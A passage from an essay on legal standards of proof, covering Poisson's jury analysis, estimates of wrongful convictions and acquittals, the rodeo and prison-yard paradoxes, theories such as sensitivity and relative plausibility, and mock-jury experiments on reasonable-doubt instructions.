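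This also clears up a dispute about Justice Harlan's opinion in *Winship*. Tribe and the *Harvard Law Review* took Harlan to mean that proof beyond a reasonable doubt is supposed to produce many more false acquittals than false convictions. DeKay points out that Harlan claimed only that a lower standard would free fewer guilty people and convict more innocent ones. That is true for any given group of defendants, and it does not imply that false acquittals will outnumber false convictions.

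DeKay also answers Tribe's objection that the equation for the threshold may have two solutions if the cost of a false conviction depends on how sure the jury is. He assumes, as Tribe did, that the costs change linearly with the probability of guilt. The expected cost of acquitting minus the expected cost of convicting is then a quadratic expression, which is negative when guilt is impossible and positive when guilt is certain. Such a quadratic can cross zero only once between those two points, so there is only one threshold.

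### Inferring guilt from votes

The model's inputs are invented, and real ones are hard to get, because courts have no better test of guilt than the trial itself. In 1837 the French mathematician Siméon-Denis Poisson made one of the earliest serious attempts to estimate them, using the way jurors split their votes. His *Researches into the Probabilities of Judgements in Criminal and Civil Cases* analysed official statistics on about 7,000 accused people a year. Until 1831 a French jury of twelve could convict by seven votes to five. Juries convicted 61% of the accused, and 7% of the accused were convicted by exactly that margin.

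Poisson had two unknowns. One was k, the probability that an accused person was guilty, judged before the trial began. The other was u, the probability that a juror voted correctly. A jury convicts a guilty person if at least seven jurors are right and an innocent person if at least seven are wrong, so

share convicted = k × (chance that at least 7 of 12 are right) + (1 − k) × (chance that at least 7 of 12 are wrong).

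A similar equation covers convictions by exactly seven votes. He solved the two equations and got a k of about 0.64 and a u of about 3/4. On these figures, juries convicted about 95% of the guilty and 1.4% of the innocent.

In 1831 France began to require eight votes to convict, which in effect moved the cutoff. Poisson's overall figures imply that for every 1,000 accused people, false convictions would fall from about 5 to 1 and false acquittals would rise from about 35 to 101. Treating crimes against people and crimes against property separately, he estimated about 7 false convictions and 360 false acquittals a year across France under this rule. Both counts are probably too low, because he seems to have multiplied rates per accused person by the number of people convicted. Correcting both would leave the ratio near his 50 false acquittals for each false conviction.

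Acquittals rose from 39% to 46% under the new rule, as the model predicted, because 7% of the accused had previously been convicted by one vote fewer than the new rule required. But this confirms only that jurors went on voting as before, not that they were right. Poisson's equations fit the data equally well if 36% of the accused were guilty and jurors voted correctly only a quarter of the time. The vote counts could not rule out this solution, so he relied on common sense to reject it for ordinary courts, though he thought it might suit the tribunals of the French Revolution.

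The method also assumes that jurors err independently. Oscar Sheynin, who translated the book into English, notes that Poisson never mentions the dependence between their decisions. Twelve jurors who believe the same lying witness will all be wrong, and their unanimity will look like strong evidence of guilt.

Poisson also used "guilty" to mean "convictable", that is, likely enough to be guilty that public safety required a conviction. Some of his seven mistaken convictions were therefore of people who had committed the crime but against whom the evidence was too weak to justify conviction. He regarded seven as an upper limit on convictions of truly innocent people and 360 as a lower limit on acquittals of truly guilty ones. He admitted that nobody could check these results against experience.

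### How many convictions are false?

Later researchers have looked for convictions that new evidence overturned. But hardly anyone re-examines an ordinary conviction. About 95% of felony convictions in the United States follow a guilty plea rather than a trial. Appeals rarely help because they are generally limited to procedural errors, according to *Characteristics of exonerated cases of child sexual abuse* (2026).

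Death sentences are an exception, because lawyers and judges keep reviewing them for years. They make up less than a tenth of one percent of American prison sentences but produced about 12% of known exonerations between 1989 and early 2012. In *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death*, Gross, O'Brien and colleagues (2014) used this scrutiny to estimate how many people on death row are innocent.

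American courts sentenced 7,482 people to death between 1973 and 2004. By the end of that period, 117 of them, or 1.6%, had been exonerated or had begun the proceedings that later exonerated them. This figure underestimates the share who were innocent, partly because many of the prisoners had been on death row only a short time. It also leaves out innocent people among the more than one third whose sentences courts had reduced to life in prison. Once the threat of execution was gone, lawyers and courts lost interest in these prisoners, and Gross and colleagues found that their rate of exoneration fell to about one eighth of what it had been.

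They corrected for this with survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use when patients leave a study at different times. They estimated that at least 4.1% of the prisoners would eventually be exonerated if all of them stayed under threat of execution indefinitely. Gross and colleagues consider this a conservative estimate of the share who are innocent, since even intense scrutiny misses some false convictions.

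The 4.1% figure is far above the 0.027% error rate that Justice Antonin Scalia gave for American convictions in 2006. He had divided the known exonerations, nearly all of them for murder or rape, by the number of all felony convictions, including those for car theft and tax evasion that nobody had reinvestigated. But 4.1% is not the error rate for all crimes either, and Gross and colleagues rule out that reading, according to the Austin Chronicle. Prosecutors may prosecute a horrifying murder on weaker evidence than they would accept for a burglary, and an innocent person charged with burglary may plead guilty because the sentence is short.

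One way to estimate wrongful convictions among prisoners in general is to ask them. In a survey of nearly 3,000 people entering Pennsylvania's state prisons, 6% reported a wrongful conviction, according to Penn Arts & Sciences' *Wrongful Convictions Reported for 6 Percent of Crimes*. The researchers treat this as an upper bound because they assume that prisoners who answer inaccurately are more likely to deny real guilt than to admit to crimes they didn't commit. That assumption seems reasonable, and it is striking that so few claimed to be innocent.

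None of these rates shows whether juries apply the right standard. A threshold of 91% allows a 9% chance of innocence in the least certain conviction, but most convictions are more certain than that. In the worked example with half the defendants guilty and a d' of 2, about 3.5% of the people convicted are innocent, even though the jury always applies the 91% threshold. An error rate of 4% is therefore compatible with jurors applying the ten-to-one standard exactly.

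### How many acquittals are false?

A frequency ratio also requires the number of false acquittals, for which the evidence is much worse. American prosecutors cannot retry an acquitted defendant, so almost nobody looks for new evidence of guilt. Laudan, in *When the 'Not-Guilty' Falsely Pass for Innocent*, tries to estimate the number from arrests for violent crime in the United States in 2008. He counts a case as a false acquittal whenever a guilty person goes free after arrest, even without a trial.

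| What happened after arrest | People | Laudan's estimate of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Conviction | 360,000 | 11,000 innocent (3%) |
| Acquittal at trial | 15,000 | 11,200 guilty (75%) |
| Charges dropped or dismissed | 217,000 | 81,000 guilty (37%) |

For trials, Laudan relies on two older sources. Scottish juries can acquit with a verdict of "not proven" as well as "not guilty", and 71% of Scottish homicide acquittals in the mid-2000s were "not proven". He takes a "not proven" verdict to mean that the jurors thought the defendant was probably guilty. He also uses Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel's study *The American Jury* (1966), in which judges described only 5% of trials as clear cases for acquittal. About a third of violent-crime trials end in acquittal, so he infers that only 15% of acquittals were clear and that the other 85% were close enough that the defendant was probably guilty. He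 settles on 75%, between the two results.

For charges that never reached a verdict, he uses prosecutors' stated reasons for dropping them. In about 56% of these cases, the reason had nothing to do with innocence, such as a staff shortage or the defendant's agreement to testify against someone else. He assumes that two thirds of these defendants were guilty, or about 37% of all those whose charges were dropped, because juries convict about two thirds of those who go to trial.

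The totals are about 93,000 false acquittals and 11,000 false convictions, or 8.5 to 1. This is close to Blackstone's ten, but it is little evidence of how juries apply reasonable doubt, because nearly nine tenths of the false acquittals come from charges that prosecutors or judges dropped. The ratio also depends heavily on the assumptions. If half as many of the people in dropped cases were guilty, it would be below 5 to 1. If 6% of convictions were false, which is the upper bound from the Pennsylvania survey, it would be about 4 to 1.

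In *Laudan's Error. Reasonable Doubt and Acquittals of Guilty People*, the legal philosopher Diego Dei Vecchi argues that the 75% figure for trials has no proper basis. Laudan's evidence is what judges and jurors believed, and a strong belief in someone's guilt is not evidence that the person is guilty. Dei Vecchi notes that Laudan ought to agree, since he has long criticised the reasonable doubt standard for treating a juror's confidence as proof. The beliefs themselves are also uncertain, because Scottish jurors may say "not proven" whenever the evidence falls short, however weak it is, and keep "not guilty" for people who seem positively innocent.

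This criticism succeeds against the figure of 75%, but Dei Vecchi takes it further. He imagines a community whose fact-finders always judge probabilities perfectly, and in which 85% of acquitted defendants were between 60% and 89% likely to be guilty. He says that even there, nobody could call 85% of the acquittals false without new evidence about the cases. Doing so would mean applying a lower standard of proof and counting the difference in verdicts as error.

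Laudan is right that 85% would be the wrong number. But perfectly accurate probabilities would allow a good estimate without any new evidence. If 850 out of 1,000 acquitted defendants were 75% likely to be guilty on average, about 640 of them would be guilty, although nobody could tell which ones. His mistake is to count everyone who is probably guilty as guilty. The more serious obstacle is that nobody knows whether real judges and jurors estimate probabilities accurately.

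Findley (2018), in *Reducing Error in the Criminal Justice System*, gives reasons not to assume that acquitted defendants are guilty. In cases where DNA evidence later overturned a conviction, nearly all the prosecutors, judges and juries had been convinced of the defendant's guilt, and appeal courts had often called the evidence overwhelming. A judge's impression that an acquittal was a close decision is therefore weak evidence that the defendant was guilty. Juries also sometimes acquit out of sympathy or because they think a law is unjust, and Findley doubts that such verdicts are errors. The legal scholar Daniel Givelber, whom Findley cites, concludes that most acquitted defendants are probably innocent.

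Findley also challenges the estimate for dropped charges. Laudan assumes that people the police arrest are more likely than not to be guilty, but an arrest requires only probable cause, which can be well below 50%. And prosecutors who believe a defendant is guilty but have a weak case often offer a plea bargain generous enough for the defendant to accept, rather than drop the case. This can produce a false conviction instead of a false acquittal.

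Laudan wants a lower standard of proof, at least for people with previous convictions. In *The Elementary Epistemic Arithmetic of Criminal Justice* (2012), he rejects Blackstone's ratio as a guide and instead compares the risk of false conviction with the risk of becoming a victim of crime. Findley would first improve the evidence, since that can reduce both errors. Recent figures on American exonerations suggest there is much room for improvement. In 2026 *Comparative perspectives on wrongful convictions* reported that perjury or false accusation was a factor in 64.7% of them, official misconduct in 61.6%, misleading forensic evidence in 29.0% and mistaken identification in 27.1%, with most cases involving several causes. In signal detection theory, these are mostly faults that lower d'. A higher cutoff would have protected some of the defendants but freed more guilty people, while honest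 witnesses and sound forensic work would have protected them without freeing more of the guilty.

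## Is a standard of proof a level of probability?

Two invented cases from the 1970s suggest that a claim should not always win just because the evidence makes it probable enough, or at least that hardly anyone believes it should. This is a problem for the view that a standard of proof is simply a probability threshold set by how bad each of the two errors is, because on that view any evidence that meets the threshold should win the case.

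### The rodeo and the prison yard

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen published the first case in 1977. A thousand people watch a rodeo, but only 499 paid. The organisers issued no tickets, and nobody can say who paid. The organisers pick a spectator at random and sue for the price of admission. The chance that this person did not pay is 50.1%, so the claim is more likely true than not and the organisers should win. By the same reasoning, they should win against everyone else in the crowd, and collect 499 admissions from people who had already paid.

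The law professor Charles Nesson gave a criminal version in 1979. A hundred prisoners are exercising in a yard when 99 of them attack and kill the only guard. Nobody can tell which prisoner took no part. Any prisoner the state puts on trial is 99% likely to be guilty, well above the 91% threshold derived from Blackstone's ratio.

Most people would not make the spectator pay or convict the prisoner. Experiments have found the same reluctance, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism*. The relative harm of the two errors does not explain this reluctance. Convicting all hundred prisoners would produce one false conviction, and acquitting them all would produce 99 false acquittals. If a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, acquitting them all does almost ten times as much harm. A higher threshold would not solve the problem either, because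 a larger yard would raise the probability of guilt too. If one prisoner in ten thousand were innocent, that probability would be 99.99%.

Real courts have faced milder versions of this problem. In 1941 a bus forced a driver in Winthrop, Massachusetts, into a parked car and did not stop. She had not seen the bus clearly, so she sued Rapid Transit, the only company with a bus line on that street. Private and chartered buses also sometimes used the street. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945) the state's highest court accepted that the mathematical chances perhaps favoured her somewhat, but ruled against her.

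Courts' reluctance to rely on statistics is puzzling because they accept other evidence that is no more reliable. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) compares two lawsuits against an imaginary Blue Bus Company. In one, the evidence is that the company owns 70% of the buses in the area. In the other, an eyewitness says the bus was a Blue Bus, and 70% of such identifications are correct. The risk of error is the same, but only the second plaintiff is likely to win.

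One response is that the intuition is a prejudice. Eyewitnesses are often wrong, and a court that rejects good statistics will make more mistakes. Another is that the plaintiff in the bus case offers suspiciously little evidence. A plaintiff who could have looked for a witness or a driver's log, but offers only the company's market share, gives the court a reason to lower its estimate of the probability that the company is responsible. This may well be right about the bus case, but it does not apply to the prison yard case, where there is no more evidence to find.

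### Would the verdict have been different?

Enoch and colleagues begin their own explanation with a lottery. You hold a ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning, and the draw has taken place, but you have not heard the result. You can be nearly certain that you lost, yet you do not seem to know it. If you then read the winning numbers in a newspaper and they are not yours, you do seem to know, even if the possibility of a misprint means the chance that you won is still one in a million. If your ticket had won, the newspaper would probably have printed its number, but the odds would have been the same. They call a belief *sensitive* if the person would most probably not have held it if it had been false.

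A verdict based on market share is not sensitive, because if another company's bus had caused the accident, Blue Bus would still own 70% of the buses and would still lose. A verdict based on the eyewitness's testimony usually is sensitive, because she would probably not have named Blue Bus if she had seen a different bus.

It is less obvious why a court should care whether its evidence gives knowledge. Enoch and colleagues ask whether you would rather your children lived under a criminal justice system that convicts only on evidence of the kind that gives knowledge, or one that sometimes convicts on other evidence but convicts fewer innocent people. They think choosing the first would be a kind of fetishism about knowledge, and it is hard to disagree.

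Their positive argument is about incentives and is adapted from the legal scholar Chris Sanchirico's work on character evidence. John is outside a stadium, deciding whether to buy a ticket. If 98% of the crowd are gatecrashing and courts treat that figure as proof, they will convict him whether he pays or not. If nearly everyone is paying, they won't convict him even if he climbs the fence. Either way, the law gives him almost no reason to pay. A camera on the fence would give him one, because what it records depends on whether he climbs over.

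The incentive argument seems the best reason offered for the refusal, and it is compatible with weighing the harms of errors. The usual calculation includes the harm of errors among a fixed group of defendants. Under the incentive argument, it would also include any effect that the kind of evidence courts accept has on how many people break the law.

Enoch and colleagues concede that this argument does not cover every case. Someone who knows that there will be no crime unless he commits it is not in John's position, because if he stays honest there will be nothing to charge him with. A bus company's managers decide how long drivers may work and what precautions to take, and it is an open question whether liability by market share would make them more careless.

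The philosopher Martin Smith, in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?*, argues that the sensitivity test also misclassifies evidence. Suppose the eyewitness correctly identified a Blue Bus but has a grudge against the company and would have blamed it even if the bus had been another company's. Her testimony is not sensitive, but a court that knows nothing of the grudge may properly rely on it. Or suppose people carry 100 televisions out of a shop during a riot, only one of which was paid for, and the police catch Joe with one. If Joe is an opportunist who would have left without a television had he not stolen one, the evidence against him is sensitive. It would still be wrong to convict him merely because 99 of the 100 were stolen.

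A court also could not apply the test, because it could not tell whether the evidence is sensitive without knowing whether Joe is guilty. These objections succeed against sensitivity as a standard for jurors, but they are weaker against the incentive argument, which lawmakers can use when they decide in advance what kinds of evidence should be enough.

### Would a mistake need explaining?

Smith proposes a different condition, *normic support*. Evidence gives a claim normic support if, given that evidence, the claim would need more explanation if it were false than if it were true. If an eyewitness names Blue Bus and the bus turns out to belong to someone else, there must be an explanation, such as that she lied or that another company had copied the logo. If the only evidence was that Blue Bus owns 90% of the buses, no explanation is needed, because the bus was one of the other 10%.

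A court can judge this from the evidence before it, without first deciding whether the defendant is guilty. The prison yard figures give no normic support to any one prisoner's guilt, since somebody had to be the one who stood aside. Smith would keep the probability threshold and add the condition to it. So many things can distort an eyewitness's memory that an error may be quite likely, even though any particular error would have an explanation.

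DNA evidence is the hardest case for Smith. The police sometimes identify a suspect only by running DNA from a crime scene through a database, which lawyers call a cold hit. Under Smith's condition, a cold hit alone could never justify a conviction, because an innocent person could match by coincidence and a coincidence needs no special explanation. But some American courts have held that it can. In 2008 a Missouri appeals court accepted such evidence where the chance of another source was one in a quintillion and the DNA did not look like the result of casual contact. Smith leaves open whether to reject the courts' view or his condition. At one in a quintillion, we should surely reject the condition, since a coincidence that rare is far less likely than a lying eyewitness.

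He also does not explain why courts should want normic support. As Enoch and colleagues point out, a mistaken verdict harms the defendant just as much whether or not the mistake has an explanation.

### Two elements at 60%

Most legal claims have several elements, each of which the plaintiff must prove, and this creates a separate problem for probability thresholds. Cheng (2013), in *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof*, gives the example of a car accident. The plaintiff says the defendant was speeding and the crash injured her neck. The defendant says he was not speeding and her neck was already bad. Suppose the jury thinks each element is 60% likely and that the two are independent.

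| | The crash injured her neck (0.6) | Her neck was already bad (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| He was speeding (0.6) | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| He was not speeding (0.4) | 0.24 | 0.16 |

The plaintiff has shown that each of the two elements is 60% likely, which meets the preponderance standard, so under the usual rule she wins. But the probability that both are true is only 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, which leaves a 64% chance that the defendant owes her nothing. With a third element at 60%, the probability that all three are true would fall to about 22%. If the court instead required her whole claim to be more likely than not, she would need about 71% on each of the two elements. The defendant could then make it harder for her to prove speeding merely by disputing the injury.

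In real cases, the elements are often not independent. If the plaintiff's case depends on a single witness who is either honest or lying about everything, the two elements are true or false together, and the probability of both may be close to 60%. This dependence reduces the problem but does not remove it.

Cheng's solution is to treat the civil standard as a comparison between stories. The plaintiff's story, at 0.36, is more probable than any one of the three ways in which she could be wrong, so she wins. The defendant may not add the three probabilities together, because "either I wasn't speeding or your neck was already bad" is not an account of what happened. The philosopher Rafal Urbaniak, whose objection the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, asks why the alternatives should be split up, since the defendant is not liable if any of them is true. In a hundred such lawsuits,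 Cheng's rule would produce 64 mistaken awards and avoid 36 mistaken refusals. Cheng assumes that the two errors are equally bad, so by his own assumption the rule does more harm than good here, and he accepts that judging stories separately is probably not the best rule for social welfare.

Clermont, in *Common Sense on Standards of Proof*, would use fuzzy logic, in which a claim is as likely as its weakest element, so the plaintiff's claim would be 60% likely. But two fair coins both land heads 25% of the time, not 50%, and the jury in this case is uncertain about two events in much the same way. The simplest answer is to apply the standard once, to the whole claim. This would reduce errors, but it would change the law rather than explain it.

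### Comparing likelihoods

Cheng also uses comparison to explain the rodeo. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two stories after the evidence are

odds before the evidence × (probability of the evidence if the plaintiff's story is true ÷ probability of the evidence if the defendant's story is true).

The second term is the *likelihood ratio*. Cheng thinks that civil courts treat the two sides as equally credible at the start, so the first term is 1 and the plaintiff wins only if the likelihood ratio is above 1. He argues that the probability that 501 people in the crowd did not pay is the same whether or not this spectator paid, so the ratio is 1 and the organisers lose. A witness is much more likely to come forward and say she saw the spectator climb over the wall if he really did, so her testimony raises the ratio above 1.

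This also explains why courts readily accept some statistics. When the question is whether a chemical can cause a disease, a study is much more likely to find a higher rate of disease among exposed people if the chemical is harmful than if it is harmless.

Cheng's rule gives the same answer if 999 of the 1,000 spectators did not pay, though many people would then hesitate to accept it. The legal scholar Christian Dahlman also disputes that the likelihood ratio is 1. It could be higher if jurors begin with no idea how many people gatecrashed and treat every number from 0 to 1,000 as equally likely. If they then learned that a randomly chosen spectator had gatecrashed, they would consider larger numbers more probable. On this assumption, the likelihood ratio is 501/499, slightly above 1, for "501 did not pay" and 999 for "999 did not pay". These are the same odds that the simple proportions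 gave, so the paradox returns.

The rule can also go badly wrong when there is a witness. Suppose only one spectator in 1,000 gatecrashed, and the witness is ten times as likely to accuse a gatecrasher as someone who paid. The likelihood ratio is 10, so the organisers win. But the odds that the accused spectator gatecrashed are 10 to 999, a probability of about 1%. Cheng admits that his version of the standard neglects base rates.

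### The better explanation

The legal scholars Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo compare explanations of the evidence without assigning them numbers. *Relative Plausibility and its Critics* (Pardo and Allen, 2018) defends their theory, called relative plausibility, as a better account of legal proof than any probabilistic one. Under this theory, the side with the better explanation wins a civil case. In a criminal case, according to *Evidence, probability, and relative plausibility* (Allen and Pardo, 2023), there is a reasonable doubt if the prosecution has no plausible explanation, or if the defence has one, even if it is less plausible than the prosecution's. *Legal Epistemology and Legal Proof* (Pardo, 2026) lists what American judges look for when deciding whether a jury could reasonably accept an explanation. For example, it should be consistent with the evidence and with background knowledge,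 and important parts of it should not lack support.

This describes the trial of Adams rather well, since his explanation for having the horse was impossible. The theory also seems to give the popular answer in the prison yard, because "I was the one who stood aside" fits every known fact and so looks like a plausible defence.

It is hard to specify how plausible an explanation has to be to raise a reasonable doubt. The prisoner's story has a 1% chance of being true. If that is enough, a defendant identified by an eyewitness could claim that the eyewitness is lying. That claim may be more than 1% likely and may fit the known facts just as well. Relative plausibility needs some way to tell these defences apart. Wittlin, in *Common problems of plausibility and probabilism*, argues that it is no better than probabilism at providing an objective measure of the strength of evidence. Like Schwartz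 and Sober, she argues that it also faces the problem of several elements, but she thinks that neither difficulty seriously threatens accuracy.

Pardo doubts that any standard could produce the chosen ratio of errors that Laudan hoped for. If a judge could tell precisely whether the evidence met the standard, a jury would have nothing left to do, and if nobody can tell precisely, the ratio will not be precise either. Pardo still agrees that higher standards are meant to shift the risk of error from one side towards the other, which is a more modest aim.

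Other scholars deny that relative plausibility and probability are rival theories. Gelbach (2019), in *It's all relative*, finds relative plausibility an attractive description of fact-finding and sees no conflict with probability. Lazic (2026), in *Relative Plausibility Versus Probabilism*, borrows the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between describing a computer program by the task it performs, such as sorting numbers, and describing it by the steps it uses. Lazic argues that relative plausibility describes the fact-finder's task, which is to compare explanations, while probability theory supplies the steps. He relies on Richard Cox's theorem that degrees of plausibility must follow the rules of probability if they are numbers and meet certain requirements of consistency. Relative plausibility is then the odds between two explanations, given the evidence. This account can hold even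 though jurors do not calculate, just as physics applies to cyclists who do no calculations.

Lazic argues persuasively that comparing explanations is compatible with using probabilities. But if plausibility means odds, the prosecution's explanation in the prison yard case is 99 times as plausible as the prisoner's, and the paradox remains. If Allen and Pardo want to acquit him, they need plausibility to mean something other than odds.

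Lazic's answer to the problem of several elements does not work either. For two elements at 70% each, he multiplies the odds, (0.7/0.3) × (0.7/0.3), and gets odds of about 5.4 to 1 in the plaintiff's favour. This calculation compares the chance that both elements are true (0.49) with the chance that both are false (0.09), and leaves out the cases in which only one is false. With those cases included, the defendant is ahead by 0.51 to 0.49.

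Consistency is also a weaker requirement than it sounds. Dale proves that any juror who would acquit on no evidence and convict on some possible evidence can be represented as applying a probability threshold. This includes a juror who convicts whenever at least two witnesses testify, whatever they say. Calling the standard a probability therefore does little to determine verdicts unless one also specifies what evidence may change the probability, and by how much.

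### Statistics about a class, evidence about a case

The practical dispute is over what evidence a party with the burden of persuasion must present. If a high enough probability is sufficient, the party can win by showing that the defendant belongs to a class whose members are mostly liable, much as a developer might cite its AI system's pass rate in tests to prove the system will be safe in a particular use. Otherwise, the party also needs evidence about the specific case.

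The line between the two kinds of evidence is not sharp. How far to trust an eyewitness depends on how often similar witnesses are right, and how much a DNA match proves depends on how many people share the profile. But the witness saw the bus, and someone left the DNA at the scene, so both normally depend on what happened. By contrast, the number of people who paid at the rodeo would have been almost the same whether or not any one spectator paid.

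Courts sometimes accept statistics about a class even when the question is who caused a particular injury. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman blamed her cancer on a drug that several companies had sold, but she could not find out which of them had made the doses in question. The Supreme Court of California allowed liability in proportion to each company's share of the market. Over many lawsuits, a company would pay for roughly the harm its own sales had caused, so the objection based on incentives is much weaker here than in the rodeo case.

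The prison yard example is consistent with using probability to measure the risk of error, since convicting any one of the prisoners would carry only a 1% risk. Courts have a good reason to demand evidence about the particular case where people would otherwise have less reason to obey the law, but demanding it in the yard lets 99 killers escape conviction.

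## Do jurors and judges apply the standard they are given?

Raising the standard of proof makes false convictions rarer only if fact-finders then demand more proof. To find out whether they do, researchers have asked jurors and judges what the standards mean to them and given mock jurors the same trial under different instructions. Most people know that reasonable doubt is a demanding standard, but they often seem to decide by a lower one.

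### What the words mean to people

Simon and Mahan (1971), in *Quantifying Burdens of Proof*, asked roughly 350 American judges, 69 people on jury duty in Illinois and 88 sociology students how likely guilt would have to be for them to convict, and asked a similar question about the preponderance of the evidence, the civil standard. These are the median answers.

| | Judges | Jurors | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
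| Beyond a reasonable doubt | 88% | 86% | 91% |
| Preponderance of the evidence | 54% | 75% | 74% |

The three groups nearly agree about reasonable doubt, with answers close to the 91% threshold that follows from Blackstone's ratio, but they disagree about the preponderance standard. The law requires only that a claim be more likely true than not, but jurors and students thought it had to be about 75% likely. That threshold would make sense if ordering a defendant to pay money he does not owe were three times as bad as turning away a plaintiff with a good claim.

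The jurors' answers varied widely. Of the 69 jurors, 25 said they would need to be completely certain of guilt, which would make it almost impossible to convict anyone. Another 11 would convict at 50% or less, though some of them may have misread the question. Jurors also wanted more proof for more serious crimes. Their median rose from 75% for petty larceny to 95% for murder, while the judges' rose only from 87% to 92%. Kaplan might have sympathised with the jurors, but the law sets the same standard for both crimes.

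Judges' answers have changed little since then. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) reports a survey of 124 judges, nearly all from state trial courts, who attended training conferences between 2007 and 2012. On average, they put proof beyond a reasonable doubt at 90%, clear and convincing evidence at 73% and the preponderance of the evidence at 54%.

People may apply a different standard from the one they describe. Simon and Mahan's jurors listened to a recorded homicide trial before answering these questions. Some gave a verdict and then estimated the probability of guilt, and those who voted guilty put it at 78% on average. The others estimated the probability first, and those who then voted guilty put it at 68% on average. A juror who convicts at 78% cannot be applying a higher threshold, so many of these jurors must have convicted on less proof than the typical juror claimed to require.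 Those who voted guilty may have had the lowest standards, but such people would also vote on a real jury.

Asking for a probability first also seemed to make people more cautious, with guilty votes falling from 51% to 38% among jurors and from 20% to 9% among students. Simon and Mahan had not expected this and thought it might matter for the courts. But each group had only 32 to 44 people, and differences of this size could easily arise by chance. Schweizer later tested 383 people on a civil case, varying the order of the two questions, and found no effect.

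### Legal labels and numbers

If jurors see little difference between the standards, changing the standard in their instructions should not change their verdicts much. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* reports that Kagehiro and Stanton (1985) and MacCoun and Kerr (1988) both ran mock trials in which students who heard a stricter legal definition reached much the same verdicts as other students.

Kagehiro and Stanton also stated the standards as probabilities of 51%, 71% and 91%. This time the students found for the side with the burden of persuasion less often as the number rose, as the law intends. Kagehiro's later article, *Defining the Standard of Proof in Jury Instructions* (1990), reports that numbers worked both alone and together with the legal definition. Kagehiro attributes this to a percentage's clear place on a scale from 0 to 100. A juror who hears "clear and convincing" has no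 such scale, and usually doesn't hear the other standards to compare it with.

Woody and Greene (2012), in *Jurors' Use of Standards of Proof in Decisions about Punitive Damages*, found much less sign that jurors apply the standard they are given. Punitive damages are an extra sum that a court orders a defendant to pay as punishment, and American jurisdictions differ on which of the three standards the plaintiff must meet. The mock jurors read summaries of two personal injury trials and applied one of the standards, stated either in words or as a number. They were as likely to find the defendant liable under reasonable doubt as under a preponderance, and stating the standard as a number made almost no difference.

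Woody and Greene suggest that jurors avoid effortful reasoning when the material is complicated or ambiguous. The subject may also matter. Deciding whether a company deserves punishment partly means judging how badly it behaved, and a probability threshold is of little use to a juror who is outraged by conduct that nobody disputes. If so, a numerical standard may help more when the parties dispute what happened, as they did in Adams's trial. But the two sets of experiments differ in too many ways to be sure of this, and together they do not show that a number reliably fixes the problem.

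The wording of an instruction can change verdicts if it makes clear what jurors should do with a doubt. In 1976 Norbert Kerr and colleagues gave 645 students one of three instructions on reasonable doubt. One treated almost any doubt as reasonable, another required a substantial doubt, and the third left the term undefined. The students who could acquit on almost any doubt were the least likely to convict. This is compatible with the other experiments, because people without legal training understand "any doubt" even though the names of the standards mean little to them.

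### "You are to search for the truth"

Many American judges explain reasonable doubt correctly and then add a sentence or two about truth. Judges using Wisconsin's standard instruction ended by telling jurors "not to search for doubt" but "to search for the truth". Defendants have argued that this invites the jury to choose the more believable story, which is close to the civil standard. Appeal courts have generally disliked the language but concluded that it probably does no harm.

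Cicchini and White describe two experiments on that assumption in *Testing the Impact of Criminal Jury Instructions on Verdicts*. In the first, 200 people recruited online read about a man accused of touching a fifteen-year-old sexually over her clothing. The evidence was her accusation and his denial. Half read a proper instruction on reasonable doubt, and 16% of them voted to convict. The other half read the same instruction with the Wisconsin ending, and 29% of them voted to convict. A further 98 people received no instruction on reasonable doubt, and 29% of them also voted to convict. The ending apparently cancelled the whole effect of the instruction.

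In their replication, Cicchini and White changed nearly everything except the ending of the jury instruction. They recruited 250 people and kept 248, excluding one who was not a U.S. citizen and one who gave no verdict. The new case concerned an alleged sexual assault between two adults at a party, which the accuser reported immediately. The evidence was also stronger, since the defendant admitted taking drugs that day and being untruthful on another occasion. The mock jurors read an 887-word summary without closing arguments, then a 94-word instruction instead of the earlier 269-word one. The researchers replaced anyone who finished in under three minutes.

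| | Proper instruction only | With the "search for the truth" ending |
|---|---|---|
| Mock jurors | 124 | 124 |
| Voted guilty | 28 (22.6%) | 41 (33.1%) |
| Thought they could convict despite a reasonable doubt | 15% | 28% |

Cicchini and White report a p-value of 0.033 for the difference in verdicts, using a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the direction they predicted. The more usual two-tailed test gives about 0.066, which just misses the conventional 5% threshold. The replication alone is therefore weaker evidence than the reported p-value suggests. But the two experiments together produced 44 convictions out of 224 under the proper instruction and 70 out of 224 with the added ending. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in 200 attempts. Appeal courts that call the ending harmless have no comparable evidence for that view.

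The last row of the table comes from a question the mock jurors answered after giving their verdicts. They chose between two summaries of the instruction. Under the first, they must not convict if they had a reasonable doubt. Under the second, they could still convict if "in my search for the truth" the evidence showed guilt. Of those who chose the second summary, 54% had voted guilty, compared with 21% of the others. Cicchini and White conclude that the ending makes jurors misunderstand the burden of proof and convict as a result.

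This explanation is plausible but less certain than the effect on verdicts. Someone who had just voted guilty despite some doubt had a reason to prefer the summary that permitted doing so. The second summary also repeats a phrase that only one of the groups had read, so people in that group may have chosen it because they recognised the phrase. Misunderstanding would also explain only part of the effect. The ending increased misunderstanding by 13 percentage points, and people who misunderstood were 33 points more likely to convict. Even if misunderstanding caused all of that difference, it would account for only about 4 of the 10.5 points by which convictions rose.

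### Swiss judges and a missing loan

Professional judges might do better, since they know the standard and apply it every week. Schweizer tested this in 2012 with 76 judges and 84 judicial clerks from Berne and Zurich. Swiss law requires a civil judge to be fully convinced. The participants read about a man who says he lent a friend 20,000 francs and wants it back. There is no contract or receipt, but the friend deposited that amount in his own bank account around the time of the alleged loan, and witnesses heard talk of one. The participants decided the case and rated how sure they were that the lender's story was true.

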